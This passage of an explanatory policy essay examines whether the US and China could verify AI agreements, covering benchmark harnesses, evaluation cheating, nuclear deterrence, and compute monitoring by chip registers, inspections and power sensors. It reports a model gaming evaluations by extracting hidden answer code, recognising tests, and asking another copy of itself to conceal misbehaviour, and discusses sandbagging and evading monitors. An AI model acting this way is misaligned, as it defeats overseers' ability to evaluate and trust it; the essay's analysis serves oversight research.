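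Past pledges give another reason for doubt. Russia joined the 2022 statement on preventing nuclear war, then invaded Ukraine within weeks and threatened countries that might intervene. The promise not to aim nuclear weapons at one another was also weak, because outsiders cannot see which targets are stored in a missile's computer, and the country that owns the missile can change them quickly.

These objections are less serious for the Lima statement than for the agreement Bessent described. The Lima wording is narrow, but both governments published it, and neither has much to gain by breaking it in secret. In a conventional war, by contrast, the side that removes people from some decisions may strike faster. Liao told VOA that China's military wants AI for this speed, and the Pentagon's strategy also treats moving too slowly as the greater danger. Each side would have reason to cheat on a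 ban on autonomous military action and to suspect the other of cheating, and neither could inspect the other's command software to check.

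## What an AI breakthrough is and whether outsiders could recognise one

An AI breakthrough is an advance in AI capability large enough to change what a state could do to a rival. People also use the word for the discovery that makes it possible and for the military advantage that may follow, and these can come years apart. A treaty to limit a breakthrough would have to define something much less distinct than the subject of the Lima pledge, an order to use nuclear weapons, which both governments would recognise.

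The discovery behind an AI breakthrough is usually a new method, such as a better way to train a model. A method can let a developer build a model with new capabilities, such as finding software weaknesses that experts miss. Such a capability becomes a military advantage only once armed forces can use it, perhaps to break into a rival's networks during a war. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

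A treaty could hardly limit methods, because a method is an idea that a few researchers can keep to themselves. Yet a method could matter to governments before anyone has built anything with it. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that research may reach a point where the route to AGI is clear and a huge state effort like the Manhattan Project could greatly shorten the remaining work. If governments believed they had reached that point, their incentives to be open and cooperate could change suddenly, and they might lose interest in a treaty just when it mattered most.

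Military advantage is also hard to limit directly, because it depends on the rival's defences and may become clear only in a war. A treaty would more plausibly limit capability, but both sides would then need to measure it and get the same result.

Outsiders can detect nuclear tests fairly well. An underground explosion shakes the ground, and seismometers in other countries can record it even if the testing state says nothing, though governments may dispute a very small one. An AI model can become more capable without any event that a foreign sensor could record. For detection, the first atomic test in 1945 is therefore a poor comparison for the possible arrival of superintelligence, here meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Officials often make that comparison, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* asks how appropriate it is. Mitre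 and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, a summary of work at RAND, call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable".

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

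The scores differ mainly because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

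| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a treaty banned models that score above 80 percent, Astra would stay within the limit in every Standard run and exceed it in every Provider Adapter run. The two governments could agree to test only with the Standard harness, but a state could then pass the test and use its model with a better harness afterwards. If they instead counted the best score that any harness can produce, no tester could prove compliance, because somebody might later find a better harness.

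This happened with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores on the games puzzled the company. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how it raised them by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for a higher score, but a developer under a treaty that limited capability would have a reason not to, and a foreign inspector might not know which settings to try.

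Test scores can also mislead people who follow a rival's progress from the news. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and when both models used it, the gap was about 55 percentage points instead of 92. This was still a very large improvement, but an analyst who missed the difference in harnesses would have greatly overestimated it.

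Even a perfect score would not show that a model was AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has already surpassed human efficiency in these games. With the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. But the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and is already considering what the next generation of tests should measure. A treaty that named one test would need a new one each time models mastered the old one, and the United States and China would have to negotiate every replacement.

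### Eleven hours or 270

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had a different problem measuring Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's result depended on how METR treated cheating, which meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

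| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The tasks take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any of them. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

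Sol would fall within a treaty limit of 50 hours only if cheating counted as failure. Whether it should count depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. If the concern is whether a model can do reliable research, cheating should probably count as failure. If the concern is cyberattacks, ignoring the cheating could hide part of the danger, because getting at hidden code is a useful skill for an attacker.

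METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A Chinese inspector would have much less reason to trust scores supplied by the company under inspection. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. These difficulties are one reason some proposals would instead limit compute, which is easier to count.

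### Models that recognise a test

To certify that a model is below a limit, an inspector has to assume that the model performs as well in the test as it could elsewhere. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also reported incidents in which Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Sol's cheating was a way to raise its score, and none of this shows that it hid its abilities. But a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use could deliberately do worse in the test. A state that wanted to pass an inspection might train its model to do so.

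Inspectors could look for this in the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught it, since OpenAI might also catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It thinks testers could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A treaty inspector who got a reassuring result without such access would not know whether the model was weak or had recognised the inspection.

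### Models that outsiders cannot test

Outsiders may not have a model to test. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because of its power. People across industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, the Los Angeles Times reported, and its debut alarmed Washington and Beijing enough to start discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Beijing could react because the model's existence was public knowledge. If Anthropic had kept Mythos secret, China would have had to rely on spies or leaks.

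Outsiders learn of a new capability some time after it exists, because a developer has to train and test a model before announcing it. Staged release adds only a little to this delay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, announced access for a limited set of organisations first and for paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

Companies usually want customers to hear about their models, but a secret military project would have no such incentive, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no such project exists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that some Americans wonder whether China's focus on practical applications is a "fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains". The newspaper reported that most insiders think China's stated priorities are genuine.

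### The argument for a decisive advantage

Many American policymakers treat AI as a race in which the winner takes everything, Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS told the Los Angeles Times. For a breakthrough to give one state that kind of dominance over a nuclear-armed rival, four things would have to be true:

1. The breakthrough comes suddenly, for example because AI begins to improve itself.
2. The state that makes it can quickly turn it into military power.
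3. The rival cannot catch up in time.
4. The rival cannot deter the leading state by threatening nuclear retaliation.

Very fast progress would make all four more likely, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk.

Evidence on whether AI breakthroughs happen suddenly is mixed. ARC Prize described Astra as a "step-function change", and its staff had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could solve the games. But METR thought Sol was broadly in line with other leading models a few months earlier. A sudden jump in one skill now looks quite likely, but the evidence for a sudden jump in everything a war would require is much weaker.

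The strongest case for quick military use of an AI breakthrough is in cyberspace, because software does not have to be manufactured. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent. Such a model might find enough weaknesses for an attacker to disable a rival's ability to strike back in cyberspace, though the rival might still have its nuclear weapons. Mitre also told the senators that, historically, adopting a military technology well has mattered more than discovering it first.

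Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the nuclear question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit careers organisation. Winter-Levy expects institutions to slow the military use of a breakthrough even if the technology changes overnight, because armed forces have to test it and revise their plans. A missile defence system or a network of ocean sensors would also take years to build, and a rival could watch the construction.

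AI that analyses intelligence could be an exception. A state could apply a better model to the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, without any change that a rival could see. Such an advance could become useful quickly and stay hidden for longer than most others.

### Whether a rival could catch up

China is short of computing power and money for advanced AI. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that some leaders of Chinese AI laboratories have said they may never catch their American competitors. When the newspaper reported this in May, investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion.

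Chinese companies may be able to copy some of what they cannot afford to develop. In a memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers at a fraction of the cost. It did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. A company cannot distil a model it has no access to, so a developer that withholds a model can protect its lead as well as hide it.

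Measured gaps between models also depend heavily on the test. Transformer reported that METR's 11.3-hour estimate put Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. In September, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. These comparisons between American models don't measure how far behind China is, but they show how quickly a lead can change. A rival that can protect its nuclear forces also does not need to match the leader's AI to stay safe.

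### Finding submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Lalwani describes three ways an attacker could defeat it: destroying all the rival's weapons at once, disabling the command network, or intercepting the missiles that survive. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that attackers have been unable to find every launcher and submarine, and have lacked missiles fast and precise enough to destroy silos before they fire. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could solve these problems and also produce better missile defences.

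Submarines would be among the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, and the low-frequency sounds that travel far get lost in the noise from waves, ships and other sources. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An AI system might still find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites.

Researchers disagree about how well this would work. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) looked 30 years ahead and concluded that the advantages of missile submarines were "likely to evaporate". Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, also thinks that AI, sensor networks and underwater drones are eroding their stealth. But Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found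 a real improvement only in using AI to process passive sonar. He considers it incremental and sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive now. His study is better evidence about the next few years, but the Australian forecast could still prove right decades from now.

Sanchez's conclusion may apply less well to China than to the United States. According to DW, Chinese submarines have mostly had to operate from shallow waters near Hainan, where enemy sensors can easily find them. But Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a state can use the same new sensors and underwater drones to protect its submarines. Winter-Levy thinks this is easier for Russia and China because their boats usually stay near home.

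The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers have claimed an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent. DW cautions that such announcements are also a form of psychological warfare. Even if the figure were right, an attacker hunting ten submarines with independent chances of escape would have a 40 percent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

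### Mobile missiles, interceptors and command networks

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks that can move and hide. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that the United States and others are increasingly able to attack such forces. AI is well suited to part of this job because states could train it on photographs of military parades to recognise launchers. If AI narrowed the search area, an attacker would also need fewer warheads to cover it.

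Mobile launchers are still cheap to hide. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis, estimates that tracking them with radar satellites would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that inexpensive countermeasures could defeat the system. Lalwani suggests nets over roads and decoy trucks. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and these chances were independent, it would destroy all of them only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

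Missile defence has a similar cost problem, because decoy warheads are often much cheaper than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

The effect on command networks is harder to judge. Some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and could probably survive a direct nuclear hit, but AI might break into the networks electronically. An attacker could not safely test such an intrusion on the real network, since the rival might mistake it for the start of a war. Disabling the network might also fail to prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry letters of last resort and the Soviet Union built Perimeter for such a loss of command.

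AI can also help the defender deceive the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI could act as a "fog of war machine" and so help deterrence survive.

Defenders need time to use any of these measures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons only buy time for a state without comparable AI, and that such a state would eventually adapt too slowly. Replacing major weapons is slow. American builders began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). A state can put up nets and decoys much faster, although these would not protect a submarine.

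A temporary advantage is therefore more plausible than a permanent one. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But it never tracked them well enough for the United States to be able to disarm the Soviet Union.

### How much success would be enough

A state might not need to destroy every weapon to gain an advantage. If AI let the United States destroy 90 percent of China's roughly 620 warheads, about 62 would remain. Most academic specialists think that many would still deter an attack. Others, including many American officials over the years, think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable.

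A president would also have to trust the AI enough to act. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question an AI system's assessment of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Nobody could rehearse the full attack, and one missed submarine could destroy many cities. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949, but it did not use that monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.

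The argument that an AI breakthrough would give a decisive advantage is weak if progress takes years and rivals can see it. It is much stronger if AI improves within weeks and the first military gain is in intelligence analysis, where a rival may not notice it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the evidence on AI and nuclear escalation as at an early stage at best, and suggests that the risks of AI could also make leaders more cautious.

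A rival might act before it knew whether a breakthrough had happened. Mitre warned the senators that beliefs about a lead could matter as much as the lead itself. A government that feared losing its deterrent might threaten to sabotage the other side's AI project or change how it runs its own nuclear forces. Winter-Levy expects some states to move their launchers faster, cut back on communications or let lower-level commanders order a launch. These steps make a disarming attack harder but accidents more likely. A false report of an American breakthrough could lead China to give local commanders the launch authority that its leaders now keep for themselves.

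## How large training runs could be monitored

A limit on compute would restrict the amount of calculation used to train a model, regardless of what the finished model can do. Inspectors would not have to agree on a test harness or decide whether cheating on a test counts. They could also start inspecting before the model is finished, because a large training run occupies many chips for weeks or months.

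Chips are easier to monitor than the other inputs to AI development, because data and algorithms fit on a disk and electricity powers almost everything else in a country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases its proposals on accounting for the use of AI chips. Few companies can make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits.

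Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for its risk. Developers also learn to get the same results from less compute, so models trained below a fixed threshold would gradually become more capable.

### From a compute threshold to a number of chips

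Four numbers determine the compute in a training run:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

The formula includes the share of capacity used because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for other chips. Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a state has chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 percent of capacity. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the state needs about 289,000 chips to reach the threshold in that time.

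If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment, the run needs about 400 megawatts. The per-chip figure is realistic, since Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each. A run at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would need a tenth of the chips and power.

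| | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 100 days | 289,000 | 28,900 |
| Power | 405 megawatts | 40.5 megawatts |
| Share of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Sites needed if each stays below 10 megawatts | 41 | 5 |

The last row matters because satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Either run would be well above 10 megawatts if the state put all the chips in one place.

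A state could use fewer chips by training for longer. Over a year, a run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 79,000 chips and 111 megawatts, which would still be conspicuous. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts, close to the limit of reliable detection. A state could also spread the chips over many small sites, though the sites would have to exchange data over long distances. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that distributing training this way will lose little efficiency, so that their proposals would still work if that proves true.

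### Satellites, power data and human sources

National technical means are satellites and other intelligence tools that a state uses without its rival's permission. Satellite images can show a data centre under construction and its cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes it from other buildings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, combined images with permits and company documents to identify sites holding 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites that it could check with public sources, so an intelligence agency could probably find more.

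Satellite images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and finds that activity on the ground did not always match the announcements. States already have the satellites, and the images give away few secrets beyond a site's location and rate of growth, but they do not show what the chips are doing.

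Researchers disagree about how easily a state could hide a data centre. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early survey of ten methods, Wasil, Reed and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising because chips give off heat that is hard to mask. Baker and colleagues treat satellites only as a supplement, since a state could build underground or disguise a data centre as another kind of facility.

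Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 chips on the seabed. At a depth of 35 metres, currents would usually spread the heat too thinly for satellites to detect. An underwater microphone within about 5 to 20 kilometres might pick up the hum of the transformers, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

Maintenance would be the main difficulty for a state that tried to hide chips on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected interruptions occurred 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 289,000 chips would have one about every ten minutes. Staff on land can replace a faulty part within hours, but on the seabed they might have to lift out a sealed pod with a crane barge, which satellites could see. Teague and colleagues conclude that chips would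 be much easier to hide in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Satellites are least effective at detecting chips in such buildings, especially small ones.

Power data could reveal some of these. The 10²⁷ run would use about 970 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, and an analyst who knew how much electricity entered a site could roughly estimate how many operations its chips had done. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining grid data by espionage or installing meters. Economists have similarly compared energy use with reported growth to question China's economic figures. But a factory can use as much power as a data centre, and a data centre built beside a power plant might not appear in grid data. The method can be used now for large sites, but it is too coarse to detect small violations. Data for a whole grid would also reveal how much power a state's other industries use.

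People who work on a project can say what it is for, which images and meters cannot show. The papers that introduced GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, probably leaving out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could begin with relatively little preparation. They are less sure how well these methods would work, because a state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group. That group could shrink further as AI takes over more of the research.

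American financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. An engineer on a secret military project would take a much greater risk and might have no safe way to contact an inspector. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to meet employees regularly and in person, which would require the government's cooperation. Such meetings could reveal other secrets unless both sides agreed in advance on a narrow list of questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have international inspectors use interviews mainly to spot-check what governments report.

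### Following the chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because several small sites could train a model together and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The factory would enter each chip in a register, and every later owner would report where it went. Customs and bank records could expose purchases that do not match the register. The United States already checks on exported military equipment before licensing a sale, before shipment and after delivery.

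Inspectors could detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 28,900 of them, enough for the 10²⁶ run. If inspectors pick 100 chips from the register at random and ask to see each one, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰). This works only if the state cannot copy a missing chip's serial number onto another chip, so each chip would need an identity that is hard to fake.

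A register can't be used to monitor chips that were never entered in it. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without tracing them to particular companies, and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. The Chinese group alone contains almost four times as many chips as the 10²⁷ run would need. Nobody is necessarily hiding those chips, but a treaty would have to begin by finding out where they are.

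New chips are easier to control. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking could be enough, and that states could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. They argue that a secret factory for the most advanced chips is not feasible today because it would have to be too large and complex. But China also makes AI chips, so the system would need Chinese factories to report their output and admit inspectors.

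The register would show how many chips each company or agency has. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than what the chips do, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A basic register would need little new technology. Most of the work would be reconstructing the history of chips that companies have already sold.

### Inspecting data centres

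Inspectors allowed into a data centre could count the chips, identify their type and set up cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say states could start such visits immediately. But visits would reveal a site's layout and equipment, and governments would worry that some inspectors were spies.

Counting a site's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one for users. Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off more easily than they can establish what active chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore propose turning chips off wherever other checks leave too much doubt.

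Inspectors could also limit how the chips connect to one another. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model sends its users only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and only slow links outside it. The slow links could carry answers to users but not the updates that training requires. Dividing 28,900 chips this way would create about 226 groups, and one group working alone would take about 62 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code, and the limit would require only minor changes to existing equipment. It would become less reliable if researchers found ways to train models over slow links.

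### Lessons from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks states' declarations about their nuclear material and facilities, and Baker and colleagues took its methods as their starting point. IAEA inspectors visit some facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or piping. Inspectors could similarly visit new data centres to look for rooms that might hold undeclared chips. The agency also uses cameras designed to reveal tampering, so it does not need an inspector on site all the time.

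The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. It also uses satellite images to plan its visits. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on the same kind of help, because even a perfect count at declared sites would not reveal undeclared sites.

Host countries have also guarded against spying during nuclear inspections by having their representatives accompany the inspectors throughout. If a state refuses access, others may presume that it has something to hide, and a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation.

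Enforcement might be harder to copy because the IAEA reports apparent violations primarily to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a resolution. Under a treaty between them, each would more likely check the other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

Inspectors can confirm that a state has not put its declared uranium in a bomb by checking that all of it is still in storage. Counting chips would not rule out a forbidden training run, because a chip can take part in one without leaving its rack and look the same afterwards. Inspectors would therefore have to account for the chips' working time as well as the chips themselves.

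### Accounting for the chips' work

A data centre's operator could declare every large job its chips had run. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the declared jobs were real and accounted for nearly all the available chip time.

Inspectors could repeat parts of a declared training run to test whether it was real. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy before learning which parts they would check. The inspectors would pick an interval at random, start from the saved copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses random samples like this to keep the cost low. It appears on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that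 warns of extinction from AI.

The repeated result may differ slightly from the original because chips round numbers in different ways. *OVIG* (2026) explains that exact repeats are difficult with software built for fast training, and making them possible can raise the cost. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts a result that falls within a small margin of the original. Both designs are for commercial customers who want to check a supplier's work. A government with a strong reason to cheat would be harder to catch.

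A machine that re-runs work needs access to the model, the code and the data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose using a small data centre that both sides secure. The inspecting state would supply and protect the computers, while the inspected state would control what information left the building, ideally little more than whether the work had passed.

Even if every declared job is real, the chips may also have run undeclared ones. A million chips like those in the earlier example could do about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A hidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use 29 percent of that, but one of 10²⁶ would use only 2.9 percent. To rule out the smaller run, inspectors would have to account for more than 97 percent of the capacity. Baker and colleagues warn that checks from outside the chip are imprecise and suit agreements that can tolerate a small unexplained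 share. An operator might also claim that an ordinary job took longer than it did, so inspectors would have to look for jobs that seem unusually slow.

Inspectors could monitor network traffic with devices called taps, which would record a sample of the data that chips exchange. They could then compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Taps between individual chips would be the most useful, but manufacturers would have to redesign or modify the hardware that connects the chips. If the data is encrypted, the operator would also have to share the key.

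*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps only on the cables that enter and leave the data centre. The taps would fingerprint all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. This is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. The taps would not directly detect a forbidden run inside the building, and guards would still have to prevent someone from carrying the finished model out on a disk. The system is still a design, so inspectors could not install it yet.

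### Detecting training from a power cable

Sensors could also detect hidden training from a chip's electricity use, which researchers tested in several experiments in 2026. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a cable supplying one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of declared work, which meant idling or running a finished model, from examples that included no training. It flagged anything that looked different as suspicious.

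The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test with training hidden among declared work, it detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This result is impressive, but the test used one chip and a model with only 168 million adjustable numbers. A large run spreads a far bigger model over thousands of chips, which might produce different patterns. Kimpson also did not test an operator who studies the detector and then adjusts the disguise.

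False alarms could become a problem in a large data centre. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 289,000 chips would produce about 33,000 an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, so it isn't reliable. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands of sensors together, but they would need to test that rule on a real cluster.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the program raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning. Inspectors can run a known training job to test whether the program still responds, but this does not catch every such failure.

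Other researchers trained detectors on labelled examples of both training and permitted work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with readings of electrical current and reached 97 percent accuracy on kinds of model that the detector had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips report about their own activity, and tested them over five rounds against attempts to hide training. Kimpson reports that this approach reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. Both detectors did much worse against some disguises that were not in their labelled examples. A clamp also spares inspectors from relying on the operator's chips to report their activity accurately.

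Sensors reveal less than re-running the work does, because their readings do not contain the model or its data. Inspectors could also add sensors to existing chips. But they might need one for every chip to get precise results, and the operator would want proof that no sensor was secretly collecting anything else.

### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip could report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of a server's signal must be within about 1,500 kilometres of that server. The chip would sign each answer with a secret key. If an operator extracted the key, a device elsewhere could answer in the chip's place. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that current chips cannot reliably stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. For a similar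 reason, the draft treaty on superintelligence uses such tracking only as a supplement.

Chips could also record their work. Secure boot is meant to let a chip run only approved system software, which could log each job and sign a record of the code and data that produced a model. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, because inspectors would not have to infer the chip's activity from outside. It would also bring inspectors closest to an operator's secrets, so the chip would have to prove that a job was permitted without revealing the job's contents.

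Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of the technology in a pilot project with Anthropic that ran safety tests without exposing confidential information. But a state hiding its work from a rival faces a stronger opponent than a company hiding its model from a business partner. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related security technologies in 2024.

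Companies often cannot fix flaws in hardware they have already made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China might also each refuse to trust reports from the other's chips.

A separate security processor attached to each AI chip could avoid some of these problems. It would have a simpler job than the AI chip, so engineers could concentrate on making it secure. Operators could also add it to chips they already own. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

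Some proposals would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received permission. This would prevent violations as well as reveal them, but a rival that controlled the permissions could shut down a country's AI. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss requiring several parties to approve a shutdown.

### How soon verification could work

The four main reports agree that states would need to combine several methods, but they differ on which could come first and how much states could verify with them.

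| Report | What could start first | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, customs data and other intelligence methods | Some methods that depend on special chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, immediately | Less than two years for one add-on device, and years of research for most methods |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Sensors, taps and secure chips, depending on research |
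| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool AI resources | Rules on computing in data centres, after a few years of serious effort |

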